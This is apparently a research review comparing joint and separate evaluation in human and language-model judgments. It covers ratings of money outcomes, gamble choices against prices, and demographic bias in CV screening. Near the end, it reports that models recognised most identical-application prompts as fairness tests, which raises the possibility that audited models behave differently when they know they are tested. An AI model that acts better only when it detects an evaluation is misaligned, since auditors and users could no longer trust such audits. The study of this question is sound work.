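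In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) made almost the same prediction about people and money. They argued that someone judging a single sum can tell that a gain is good and a loss is bad, but not how good or how bad, so separate ratings should jump at zero and stay nearly flat on either side. Of the three kinds of reference information, this person has the neutral point but not the range. Someone who sees several sums together also has a range, so their ratings should climb steadily as the sums increase.

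In their own test, they asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. One group rated four sales figures side by side, and four other groups rated one figure each. All five groups rated their happiness from 1 to 9.

| Copies sold | 0 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 2.18 | 7.14 | 7.57 | 7.86 |
| Joint | 1.66 | 3.34 | 6.26 | 8.54 |

In separate evaluation, happiness depended almost entirely on whether the book sold any copies, but in joint evaluation, 80 copies looked like a poor result. When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's grade for the book, which students can easily judge alone, the curves for separate and joint evaluation were nearly the same.

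The human evidence for this pattern is not entirely consistent. A second experiment by Hsee and Zhang asked people about reading 10 or 25 pleasant or unpleasant words. A later replication, *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021), did not reproduce that experiment's result with a copy-and-paste version of the task, and found mixed support overall. But *Magnitude, Time, and Risk Differ Similarly between Joint and Single Evaluations* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) reported nine studies in which people were most sensitive to amounts close to zero, and more so in separate than in joint evaluation. A low exponent describes the same shape, steep near zero and shallow beyond it.

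So the models' ratings fit the second prediction well, but they are much weaker evidence on the other three. The first and fourth concern options with two competing attributes, and here only one attribute varies. Testing the third, that reference information will bring the modes together, would need a separate-evaluation prompt that also states the range, such as £0.20 to £12 for the sums in the game. If adding that sentence raised the exponent towards 1, it would suggest that comparison affects ratings through the information it gives. If the exponent stayed near 0.2, that would be some evidence against the hypothesis.

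Reference information may explain why the separate exponents were higher for stocks (0.26 to 0.43) than for pounds (0.16 to 0.20). A model has presumably read a lot about daily share-price moves and could judge 12% as unusually large, whereas there is no obvious standard for judging £12 in an unspecified game. But the two studies differ in other ways, so this is a guess.

Separate judgments can still distinguish larger gains from smaller ones. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave six models a survey about cleaning up rivers and lakes. Each prompt described one policy and one annual tax, and the model, acting as adviser to a household, voted yes or no. The tax at which half the votes were yes served as the policy's value. Claude Sonnet 5 valued raising all local waters to at least the second-best of six quality levels at $1,808 a year, and to at least the third-best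 at $1,220, though it never saw the two policies together.

The survey text described the quality scale, and such reference information should make a single policy easier to judge. That may be why the values differed, though Alexander and Kling had no version without the scale. The results also depended heavily on the model's generation. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 draws of the first round, even at $3,000 a year. Sonnet 5 was far less sensitive to area than to quality. It valued a one-level improvement at $1,155 for the local watershed and $1,463 for a region about 25 times as large. However, a household has good reason to care less about distant rivers, and respondents to the original survey valued the larger region no more than their own watershed.

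### What else could have straightened the ratings

The list prompt differed from the separate prompts in more than evaluation mode. It required 40 whole numbers in one reply instead of a single number, and it included three sample ratings (20, −15 and 8) to explain the format, which the separate prompts did not. A model might vary numbers more evenly when it writes them in a column, whatever they represent.

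Marks and Vollberg use the history condition to answer this. As in the separate condition, each request covered one outcome and the model replied with one number. The exponents still rose, from 0.16–0.20 to 0.34–0.56 in the pounds study, so the list format can't have caused that part of the change. The history in the pounds study also contained the model's choices between gambles, but the exponents rose in the stock study too, where the history contained only ratings.

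The answer is good but incomplete. It doesn't show how much of the remaining rise, from the history condition to the list, comes from a better view of the other outcomes and how much from the format. It also doesn't rule out an effect of length, since a prompt with a history is longer than one without. Marks and Vollberg say it isn't obvious why length alone would straighten the ratings, which seems right, but testing an equally long history of unrelated questions would settle the matter.

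The averages in the history condition also hide large differences between runs. Ratings followed nearly a straight line in some runs and nearly a step in others, probably because the first few ratings set a standard for the rest. A rating of +30 for an early 50p win leaves much less room for £12 than a rating of +3 does. In the pounds study, a curve that rises and then levels off fit best in 7 of Kimi's 30 runs and 9 of GPT-5 nano's.

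When rating the list, GPT-5 nano often gave back each amount, rounded, as its rating. It did this in 25 of its 30 runs in the pounds study and 13 of 30 in the stock study. For example, it rated winning £12 as +12 and losing £12 as −12. Marks and Vollberg count these as legitimate ratings, and dropping the trials that their automatic check flagged didn't change the result. But copying the amounts produces an exponent near 1 even if the model never compares them, so GPT-5 nano's exponent of 0.98 is weak evidence that comparison makes amounts easier to judge.

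Kimi's list ratings are better evidence. Its fitted curves put the largest gain, £12 in one study and 12% in the other, at almost exactly 50, the top of the scale. One would expect this if the model took the largest item as the best possible outcome and spread the others out below it. Marks and Vollberg point to range-frequency theory, an older account of how people adjust their judgments to the items in front of them, which predicts much the same.

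The scale's limits could also have produced some of the curvature in the separate condition. A model that rates a 20p win at +46 has only four points left for all larger wins. Marks and Vollberg did not try a wider or unlimited scale. For Kimi, though, the ceiling can't be the main cause, since its separate ratings of £1 and £10 wins were around 18 and 29, well below the maximum of +50.

The list prompt instructed the models to treat each trial as a separate, independent scenario. The ratings still became more linear, so an evaluator can't get separate judgments from a shared prompt just by asking for them.

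The experiment had only two models in all three conditions, so it shows that evaluation mode can change the shape of a model's ratings this much, but not that it usually does. Thirty runs of one model aren't like thirty people, and the confidence intervals describe only how much that model varies from run to run. The finding is more convincing because both models' ratings moved in the same direction in both studies.

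### Gains above losses

In separate evaluation, most of the models rated gains as more intense than losses of the same size, which Marks and Vollberg named "silicon gain amplification". At £1, the fitted gain rating was larger than the loss rating in eight of the nine chat models, by 1.2 to 24.3 points. Gemini 3 Flash, which had the widest gap, gave gains of £6 to £12 the top rating but rated losses of that size at only about half the lowest rating. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which rated losses as more intense below about £2 and gains as more intense above it.

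Comparison mostly removed this asymmetry. In the stock study, the asymmetry was significant only in the separate condition. In the pounds study, GPT-5 nano still favoured gains at £1 with its history in view, but not in the list. Kimi showed no significant difference with a history, and in the list it rated losses slightly more intensely than gains (5.9 against 4.6 points at £1).

Most psychologists would have expected losses to be rated more strongly than gains, because in prospect theory, the standard account of how people choose under risk, losses weigh about twice as much as equal gains. But according to *Reference-Point Theory*, some studies of rated feelings find that losses feel stronger, some find that gains do, and some find no difference. In *Models of Affective Decision Making*, Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016) ran the human task that Marks and Vollberg adapted, and their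 56 participants rated gains and losses about equally.

McGraw, Larsen and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Gains and Losses*, offer a reason for the mixed results. People tend to rate a loss against other losses and a gain against other gains, so the two sets of ratings may not share a unit. When people compare a gain directly with a loss on a common scale, the loss counts for more. Marks and Vollberg see a contrast between people and models, because comparison creates an asymmetry in people and reduces one in models. But comparison seems to shift both in a similar direction, giving losses more weight relative to gains, and the models start out giving gains more weight.

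It is unclear why ratings of gains start higher than ratings of losses. The asymmetry doesn't seem to come entirely from training models to give answers that people like, because the base model, Llama 3.1 405B, had no such training and still rated gains higher (36.9 against 28.3 at £1). But its results come from an earlier round with slightly different prompts, so they don't rule out a contribution from that training. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the cause may lie in written language, which contains more positive words than negative ones. The evaluability hypothesis doesn't explain the asymmetry.

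The study by Charpentier and colleagues is also the fairest human benchmark for the models' exponents, because each person rated many sums one after another, much as in the history condition. The human exponents were 0.51 for expected feelings and 0.43 for feelings after the result. In the pounds study, the two models' exponents with a history ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Marks and Vollberg call the models' separate ratings more compressed than the usual human estimate of 0.88, but that estimate comes from choices, which are joint evaluations on a different response scale.

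The models' choices showed little sign of the gain-loss asymmetry. Marks and Vollberg offered them 50:50 gambles against sure amounts and estimated how heavily losses counted relative to gains. The weights were between 0.88 and 1.59, where 1 means equal weight and people's weights are usually near 2. Gemini 3 Flash's choices differed widely from what its ratings would predict. Its fitted ratings are +38 for winning £1 and −32 for losing £12, so a coin flip between the two would have a positive average rating despite losing £5.50 on average. Yet when a gamble was worth less than the sure amount, Gemini took it only 5.6% of the time. The difference may come from comparing outcomes rather than from having separate values for rating and choosing. A choice puts outcomes side by side, and the asymmetry also mostly disappeared from the ratings once the models could compare.

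### A change of shape, not of rank

Every fitted exponent is above zero, so in all three conditions a larger gain has a higher fitted rating than a smaller one, and a larger loss has a lower one. These results are not a preference reversal, because the experiment has no pair of options in which A is rated higher in one mode and B in the other.

Ties could still produce a mode gap. If a model's separate ratings vary as little with the sum as GPT-4o mini's do, £10 and £5 will often get the same rating, whereas a list in which every larger sum gets a higher rating has no such ties.

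The shape affects rankings once someone combines the ratings. Suppose a developer adds up Kimi's fitted ratings to decide whether two £1 wins are better than one £10 win. The two small wins score higher with the separate ratings, by 37 points to 29, but the large win scores higher with the list ratings, by 42 to 9.

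## Choosing between gambles and pricing them

The sums of money that Marks and Vollberg used differed only in size. Gambles can differ in both the chance of winning and the amount to win, so one gamble in a pair can have the better chance and the other the larger prize. A famous preference reversal, older than the ones Hsee studied, uses pairs like this.

### The likely win and the long shot

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, had people choose between two bets and later put a price on each bet separately. One of the pairs was:

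- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (the likely win)
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (the long shot)

The average payouts are almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 students made hypothetical choices between bets in pairs like this one. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the likely win 51% of the time but gave it the higher price only 12% of the time. In every pair where they had chosen the likely win, 127 of the students (73%) set a higher price on the long shot. Students rarely chose the long shot and then set a higher price on the likely win.

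Indifference between the bets doesn't explain why some prices contradicted the students' choices. The students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the likely win, their average rating was 3.10 if their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 if they didn't.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then ran a version with real money, in which 14 students made every choice and set every price three times. Eleven of them still reversed at least once. In their transcript of an interview, one student had all three times chosen a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. His final prices were 400 points for the likely win and 550 for the long shot. A trader could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the likely win, which he prefers, and then buy the likely win back for 400. He would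 end up with no bets and 150 points fewer, and the trader could repeat the process.

The interviewer used this kind of argument on the 11 students who had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three changed only after hearing about the trading scheme. The other two said their answers reflected how they really felt. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found the effect among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

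### Measuring inconsistency in a model

In a preregistered 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 answered the same kinds of question. The experiment used 28 pairs of gambles with a likely win and a long shot, and eight check pairs in which one gamble dominated the other. For each pair, each model chose between the gambles in one fresh context and gave a selling price for each gamble in a separate fresh context. It did this ten times at its lowest reasoning setting and ten times at its highest, for each of three prompt formats. The experiment made 25,920 calls in total.

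Lichtenstein and Slovic could check each person's choices against the same person's prices. With a model, no particular choice belongs with any particular pair of prices, because every answer comes from a separate context. The experiment therefore measured how often a randomly drawn choice would conflict with randomly drawn prices:

inconsistency rate = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

Here c is the share of choices that favour the likely win, and v is the share of price comparisons in which the likely win has the higher price, with ties split evenly. The first term covers the classic reversal (choosing the likely win but pricing the long shot higher), and the second covers the opposite one.

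Suppose a model chooses the likely win in 8 of 10 tries, so c = 0.8. It prices the likely win higher in 30% of comparisons and prices the two equally in 10%. Counting each tie as half, v = 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. The inconsistency rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59.

This figure is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that answered every question at random would have c = v = 0.5 and an inconsistency rate of 0.5. A second figure helps to separate structure from noise:

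lower bound = |c − v|

The lower bound comes from matching 100 choices with 100 price comparisons so that they agree as often as possible. In the example, 80 choices favour the likely win but only 35 price comparisons do, so at least 45 of the matches must conflict, which gives a lower bound of 0.45. The other 0.14 of the disagreement depends on how the answers are paired. For the model that answers at random, the bound is zero. The lower bound is also the size of the mode gap, with the likely win as option A.

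In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, c was 0.510 and v was 0.116, which gives an inconsistency rate of 51% and a lower bound of 39%. The students' choices actually conflicted with their own prices 46% of the time, which is between these two figures.

### What the four models did

These are the results for the main prompt format, which gave probabilities as decimals:

| Average over the four models | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
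|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the likely win, priced the long shot higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the likely win higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

At the lowest setting, the inconsistency rate was close to that of a model answering at random. Random answers would split evenly between the two directions, but about 80% of the inconsistency was in the classic direction at the lowest setting, and 83% at the highest.

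Subtracting the third row from the second gives the average mode gap, because c(1 − v) − (1 − c)v = c − v. The gap was 29.4 points at the lowest reasoning setting and 20.1 points at the highest. These figures are more trustworthy than the lower bounds because chance differences in opposite directions cancel out in the average. With only ten answers per question, c and v would differ by chance even if their true values were equal, and a difference in either direction raises the lower bound. If both true values were 0.5, the bound would still average roughly 16 points.

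All four models were more consistent at their highest reasoning setting. Claude improved the most and GPT-5.5 the least. Visible answers were also about ten times as long at that setting, which may have contributed. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini became more consistent even as its answers got slightly shorter.

The rate was low on the check pairs, where one gamble dominated the other. So the models could read a gamble and price it sensibly, and most of the inconsistency arose when one gamble had the better chance and the other had the bigger prize. But we would also expect a low rate on the check pairs if noise caused all the inconsistency, since a small error rarely changes the answer to an easy question.

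### Whether noise could be the cause

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether noise could explain the human results. They assumed that each person truly prefers one of the bets but sometimes reports the wrong one, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. If p is the share of true preferences for the likely win, fitting their data required p(1 − p) to be at least 0.27 in all three experiments, but p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. Comparing the two directions of reversal directly also ruled out the nearest possible case, p = 0.5.

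However, their model gives everyone the same error rates, an assumption that later work relaxes. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) starts from a person who has one stable value for a gamble but reports it with random error. Either choices or valuations may have the larger error.

Suppose a gamble is worth exactly $10 to someone, who compares it with a sure $11. Suppose also that the person's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $4 when choosing and $0.80 when pricing. The person then chooses the sure $11 60% of the time but prices the gamble below $11 about 89% of the time. The two shares differ by 29 points even though the underlying preference is the same.

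If errors are equally likely in either direction, stable preferences imply that both shares fall on the same side of one half. The person in the example takes the sure money more than half the time and also values the gamble below that amount more than half the time.

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this idea to 323 earlier experiments on people. The usual test is whether the two shares are equal, and by that test people favoured the safer option significantly more in choices than in valuations in 56% of the experiments. A weaker test, which requires only that both shares be on the same side of one half, rejected stable preferences in 20%. The weaker test also assumes that preferences are spread symmetrically across people and unrelated to the noise.

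This test is lenient and apparently misses real effects. Two recent studies collected choices and valuations from the same people, so O'Donoghue and colleagues could link each person's answers. They assumed that preferences and errors were normally distributed, and rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. But choices were more cautious than valuations in only about half of the groups, and valuations were more cautious in the rest. So people's choices and valuations probably differ by more than noise, but not always in the direction of the classic reversal.

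Language models allow a sharper test because a model can answer the same question hundreds of times. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that experiments on people almost never collect many repeated answers from one individual, and so have to rely on assumptions about how people differ. If c = 0.8 and v = 0.35 for one pair of gambles, the shares are on opposite sides of one half, so symmetric noise around a stable preference can't have caused the difference. If c = 0.95 and v = 0.55, noise could be the cause, even though the lower bound is still 0.40.

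The lower bound therefore rules out the noise that comes from matching up independent answers, but not a difference in noise between choosing and pricing. The number of pairs with c and v on opposite sides of one half would be more informative than the average. Noise alone could produce an average gap of 29.4 points only if it were much greater in one task than the other, for example if models chose the likely win 80% of the time but priced it higher only about half the time. That is possible but seems unlikely across 28 pairs and four models.

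### Prices and the pull of payoffs

Even if the gap isn't noise, it doesn't isolate the effect of evaluation mode. The models chose between two gambles side by side but priced each gamble alone, so both the evaluation mode and the response scale changed.

The main rival explanation is scale compatibility, the tendency to give more weight to information that is in the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, and so is the amount to win, but the chance of winning is not. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) argue in *The causes of preference reversal* that payoffs therefore get more weight in pricing than in choice, and that preference reversals occur mainly because people overprice long shots.

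Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested that someone pricing a bet starts from the amount they could win and adjusts downwards for the chance of losing, but not by enough. A long shot needs a much larger adjustment than a likely win. One student defended his price for a long shot by saying that it was less than half the prize, although his chance of winning was only 7 in 36.

Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, tracked the eye movements of 24 people who made 100 choices and set 100 prices. The participants looked at a gamble's probability slightly more often than its amount when choosing (4.3 against 3.9 times), but looked at the amount more often when pricing (6.7 against 6.1 times).

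Kim and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to the answers, in which a gamble's value is the chance of winning multiplied by the amount raised to a power, α. A higher α gives the amount more influence. The average α was 0.77 for choices and 1.03 for prices, which is enough to reverse a preference between two of their gambles:

| | Value when choosing (α = 0.77) | Value when pricing (α = 1.03) |
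|---|---|---|
| 84% chance of $20 | 8.4 | 18.4 |
| 24% chance of $70 | 6.3 | 19.1 |

These results fit scale compatibility but don't establish it, because the people who priced a gamble also saw it alone. Other evidence shows that the pricing procedure matters even when the mode stays the same. In their second experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for the highest price people would pay for a bet instead of the lowest at which they would sell it. Selling prices for long shots had averaged $3.56 above the expected payout, but buying prices averaged 4 cents below it, and classic reversals became less common. The bets also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole change. Collins and James (2015) describe a later experiment in which Cox and Grether reduced reversals by having people value gambles in markets with other participants.

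There is also some support for an effect of evaluation mode. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students said that his assessment of the long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". But the evaluability hypothesis seems to predict the wrong direction. Amounts are harder to judge alone than probabilities, as the nearly flat ratings in Marks and Vollberg's separate condition suggest, so under the hypothesis amounts should weigh more in joint evaluation and help the long shot. The long shot did worse in joint choice, among both people and models. Either scale compatibility outweighed the effect of mode, or the hypothesis doesn't apply to these gambles.

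Language models may also be reproducing human answers described in their training data. Testing them on unfamiliar kinds of gamble would help to check this. To separate mode from scale, an experimenter could show a model both gambles in one prompt and ask for a price for each. Scale would be the likelier cause if the long shot still got the higher price, and mode if the prices now agreed with the choices.

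### Keeping every answer in dollars

Nobody ran that condition in the gamble experiment, but Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran a similar one with flights, apartments and hotels. They gave six models a short description of a traveller or tenant, such as someone whose main priority is a low fare, and asked two kinds of question about that person, both answered in dollars. A separate question described one item without a price and asked for the most the person would pay for it. A joint question described two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive.

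If a model's answers reflect one set of values, they have to fit together:

answer to joint question = (value of Y − price of Y) − (value of X − price of X)

Suppose a model, asked about each flight separately, values flight X at $400 and flight Y at $450, and the tickets cost $300 and $380. X is then worth $100 more than its price and Y $70 more, so the joint answer should be −$30, meaning that Y would have to become $30 cheaper to be equally attractive. An answer of +$20 would be off by $50 and would reverse the preference.

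Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times per model and compared the averages. They also checked whether joint answers were consistent with each other. The change that makes X and Y equally attractive should equal the sum of two smaller changes, one between X and a third offer and one between that offer and Y. Because this check uses only joint answers, it shows how inconsistent the models are even when the mode of evaluation stays the same.

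| | Mismatch, joint against joint | Mismatch, joint against separate | Reversal, joint against separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

A mismatch is a difference too large for sampling error to explain, and a reversal means the two methods clearly favour different offers. For every model, mismatches were more common between joint and separate answers than in the other check. Both checks compare one average with a combination of two others, so the extra mismatches don't come from combining more answers. Unequal noise is not a good explanation either, because random errors that average to zero wouldn't change the average dollar amounts.

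Ford and colleagues also looked for the set of item values that best reproduced all of a model's answers. The typical remaining error was 2 to 6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45% for hotels. In all nine combinations of item type and customer description, five of the models failed the statistical test for a single set of values. Qwen failed it in four.

This is better evidence for an effect of mode than the gamble experiment, but the two kinds of question differed in other ways. Only the joint questions listed prices, so they contained more reference information. Asking for a maximum price is also a different task from asking for a price change, even if both answers are in dollars. And the formula assumes that a dollar matters equally at every price, which may be wrong for a customer on a tight budget.

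Reversals were much rarer than mismatches, occurring in one to six of the 48 comparisons per model. The pairs in the gamble experiment followed a design known to produce reversals in people, but Ford and colleagues didn't select their flights, apartments and hotels for that purpose. The low count therefore doesn't mean that mode matters less here than in the gamble experiment.

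## Screening job candidates one by one and side by side

In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (2012), Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman had people pick workers for a task. People who judged one candidate relied on gender stereotypes, while people who judged two together relied on past performance. *Management Science* published the experiment in 2016. Harvard Kennedy School's summary for employers, of the same title, therefore recommends evaluating candidates in groups. If language models behaved the same way, a company could make its screening fairer by putting several CVs in each prompt.

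### Nine points or ten

Bohnet and colleagues first had students do two rounds of a task, either adding up sets of two-digit numbers or searching for words in a grid of letters. Other students then acted as employers and earned $1 for every correct answer their chosen worker had given in the second round. They knew each candidate's gender and first-round score, as well as the first-round average of 10.

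Every candidate had scored either 10 or 9. In separate evaluation, an employer saw one candidate and could choose that person or a random draw from the pool. In joint evaluation, an employer saw a man and a woman, one with a score of 10 and the other with 9, and could choose either of them or a random draw.

The common stereotype is that men are better at maths and women are better with words. Among these students, neither gender did significantly better at either task, and first-round scores predicted second-round scores equally well for both. The employers still used gender when they saw only one candidate:

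| Effect on a candidate's chance of selection | Separate (202 employers) | Joint (126 employers) |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring 10 instead of 9 | +9.9 points (not significant) | +46.2 points |
| Having the gender that the stereotype favours | +16.5 points | +0.9 points (not significant) |

The maths task produced a preference reversal. In separate evaluation, 65% of employers chose the man who scored 9, but 44% chose the woman who scored 10. In joint evaluation, 57% chose the woman, 3% chose the man and the rest chose the random draw.

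Performance clearly mattered more in joint evaluation than in separate evaluation, but the evidence for a change in the effect of the stereotype is weaker. That effect was 17.9 points larger in separate evaluation, but the difference was only marginally significant, and it was no longer even marginally significant when Bohnet and colleagues estimated both changes together.

They suggest two reasons for the pattern. Comparing candidates may prompt people to reason instead of following a first impression. It also gives them more information. An employer who thinks men are better at maths learns little from seeing one woman with an average score, but seeing that a woman has outscored a man gives the employer evidence against that belief. The evaluability hypothesis fits less obviously, because employers in separate evaluation knew the average score. But they didn't know the range, so they may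 not have been able to tell whether a one-point difference was large.

In a control experiment, employers saw one candidate's second-round score, which determined the employers' pay, and the gender gap disappeared. So the employers in the main experiment probably favoured men for maths because they expected men to do better, not because they disliked picking women.

The man and woman in a joint evaluation never had the same score, so the experiment doesn't show how employers choose between two people who have done equally well.

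### Matched CVs

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked language models which of two job candidates was better qualified. Each prompt contained a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a male name and one with a female name. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. Language models wrote the 700 CVs and 700 job descriptions, which covered 70 professions.

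The 22 models chose the female-named candidate in 56.9% of about 30,700 valid decisions. Every model significantly favoured women. The models also chose women more often in all 70 professions, though for carpenters the difference could be due to chance.

The models also rated the same CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10. Rozado's preprint *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025) reports an average rating of 8.65 for CVs with female names and 8.61 for CVs with male names. Rozado calls this difference of 0.09 standard deviations negligible. Gender therefore seemed to matter more in joint evaluation, the opposite of what Bohnet and colleagues found in people.

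The names seem to cause the models' preference for women. When Rozado added a line to each CV stating the candidate's gender, the share of women chosen rose to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", using each label equally often for men and women, the models chose both genders equally. Parity is expected when nothing in the prompt reveals gender, but it rules out a hidden imbalance in the CVs.

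The order of the candidates affected the models' choices more than their gender did. The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, and the preference was significant in 21 of the 22 models. The order can't explain the preference for women, because swapping the names put a woman first in half the prompts. Decisions that depend only on order pull the share of women chosen towards 50%, so the 56.9% figure may understate the effect of a name in the other decisions.

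The models also chose women more often in professions that employ more women (r = 0.48). This pattern resembles the employers' use of stereotypes, but it appeared in joint evaluation.

### How far a small difference in ratings goes

Rozado's comparison changes the response scale as well as the mode, and it isn't obvious how a gap of 0.04 rating points compares with a 56.9% share of choices. A simple model puts them in the same units. Suppose that ratings of male-named and female-named CVs are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, that the female average is 0.09 standard deviations higher, and that the two ratings in a pair vary independently. The difference between two such ratings has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single rating. The female-named CV therefore gets the higher rating in this share of pairs:

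S = Φ(0.09 / √2) = Φ(0.064) ≈ 52.5%

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The mode gap is 56.9 − 52.5 = 4.4 percentage points. There is no reversal, because women do better in both modes. For the ratings to predict 56.9%, d would have to be about 0.25, nearly three times its reported value.

The 52.5% assumes that Rozado calculated d using the standard deviation of single ratings. But dividing the test statistic for the ratings, 16.14, by the square root of the planned number of pairs, 30,800, gives 0.09, the same as the reported d. This suggests that Rozado used the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. If so, dividing d by √2 is unnecessary and the share is Φ(0.09) ≈ 53.6%. None of the 22 models showed a significant difference in ratings on its own, which is also puzzling because 1,400 pairs per model should be enough to detect an effect of this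 size.

The model also assumes that ratings vary continuously, but most were probably whole numbers near the top of the scale. If every rating were an 8 or a 9, for example, the averages would mean that 65% of female-named CVs and 61% of male-named ones got a 9. If the ratings were also independent, the woman would score higher in about 25% of pairs and the man in about 21%, with the rest tied. Splitting the ties evenly would give women 52% of pairs.

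A model that has to choose one candidate must do so even when the two are tied. If it chose the woman in 59% of the tied pairs, it would choose women 56.9% of the time overall. So the name may act as a tie-breaker, which hardly affects a rating but can decide a choice between equally good candidates. That would explain why gender mattered so little in joint evaluation in the study by Bohnet and colleagues, where employers always saw candidates with different scores.

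The result could also arise because a model's errors are correlated when it judges two CVs together, for example if it applies a stricter standard to both. If the correlation between the two judgments were about 0.87, a constant advantage of 0.09 standard deviations would be enough to produce 56.9%. The name would then count for no more in joint evaluation than in separate evaluation, but its effect would be easier to detect because there would be less noise.

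### Ties and unequal candidates

If names act mainly as tie-breakers, their influence should fall when models can declare a tie or when one candidate is clearly better. Two audits from September 2026 tested these conditions.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested nine open-weight models on 620 résumés without names. Versions of the same résumé differed only in a closing section about activities and interests, which hinted at one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds. When the models had to pick a winner, they selected minority candidates at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, which would look like severe discrimination. They also heavily favoured whichever résumé came first. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. In separate evaluation, any common difference in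 suitability scores between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100.

A tie doesn't prove that a model has no preference, because the tie option also lets it avoid revealing a slight one. Unequal candidates are a better test because they give the model a reason to rank them. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) included such candidates in its tests of five recent models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

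In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) found a reversal in how 14 models judged requests for financial aid. Asian claimants scored 0.05 points higher than White claimants when rated separately on a scale of 1 to 5, but finished 0.067 places lower when ranked together. Vohra and Ravikiran then looked for the same pattern in hiring, lending and medical triage, using names to signal race and gender.

When four applications were identical except for the names, the models tied them every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties weren't specific to race. When the applications differed in quality, the models never tied all four, and names still had no detectable effect on the rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons, which covered ratings, rankings and yes-or-no decisions, showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

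In hiring, the advantage for women was 0.03 standard deviations larger in ratings than in rankings, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.20. Rozado's results imply a difference of roughly −0.16 (0.09 − 0.25), just outside that interval. The two experiments used different models, CVs and response scales, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the larger effect in joint evaluation depends on forcing the model to choose between similar candidates.

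The models may also have behaved well because they recognised a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked what a request was for, the models described 89% of the prompts with identical applications as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the prompts with applications of different quality. Recognition is therefore less likely to explain the rankings than the ties.

### Evidence that names gain weight anyway

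Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, found signs that demographic cues can matter more in joint evaluation even when candidates differ in quality. They built 10,800 freelance developer profiles by combining skills, years of experience, daily rates, reputations and names. Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored from 0 to 10 how likely each freelancer was to be hired for each of 16 projects.

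When the model scored candidates separately, having too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points and having the wrong skills lowered it by 0.7. Replacing a European man's name with a European woman's or an Arabic man's changed the score by 0.002 points or less. Hoffmann and colleagues then had the model rank random groups of three profiles. Skill match became by far the most important attribute, while experience and reputation lost influence. Names that sounded female or Arabic gained influence, as did education.

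The greater weight on skill match resembles the human result, unlike the greater weight on names. The greater weight on names also suggests that names matter even when candidates aren't equally good, though some random groups must have contained closely matched candidates.

This evidence is preliminary. It comes from one model, and Hoffmann and colleagues compared the size of each effect as a share of all the effects, ignoring its direction. A name's share can rise because other attributes matter less, or because noisier estimates make a true effect of zero look larger. The prompt they print for the ranking task requests a score for a single profile, so the exact ranking question is unclear.

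### The answer the employer asks for

The effect of gender can change direction even within separate evaluation. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, one at a time. All five gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether they acted as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert.

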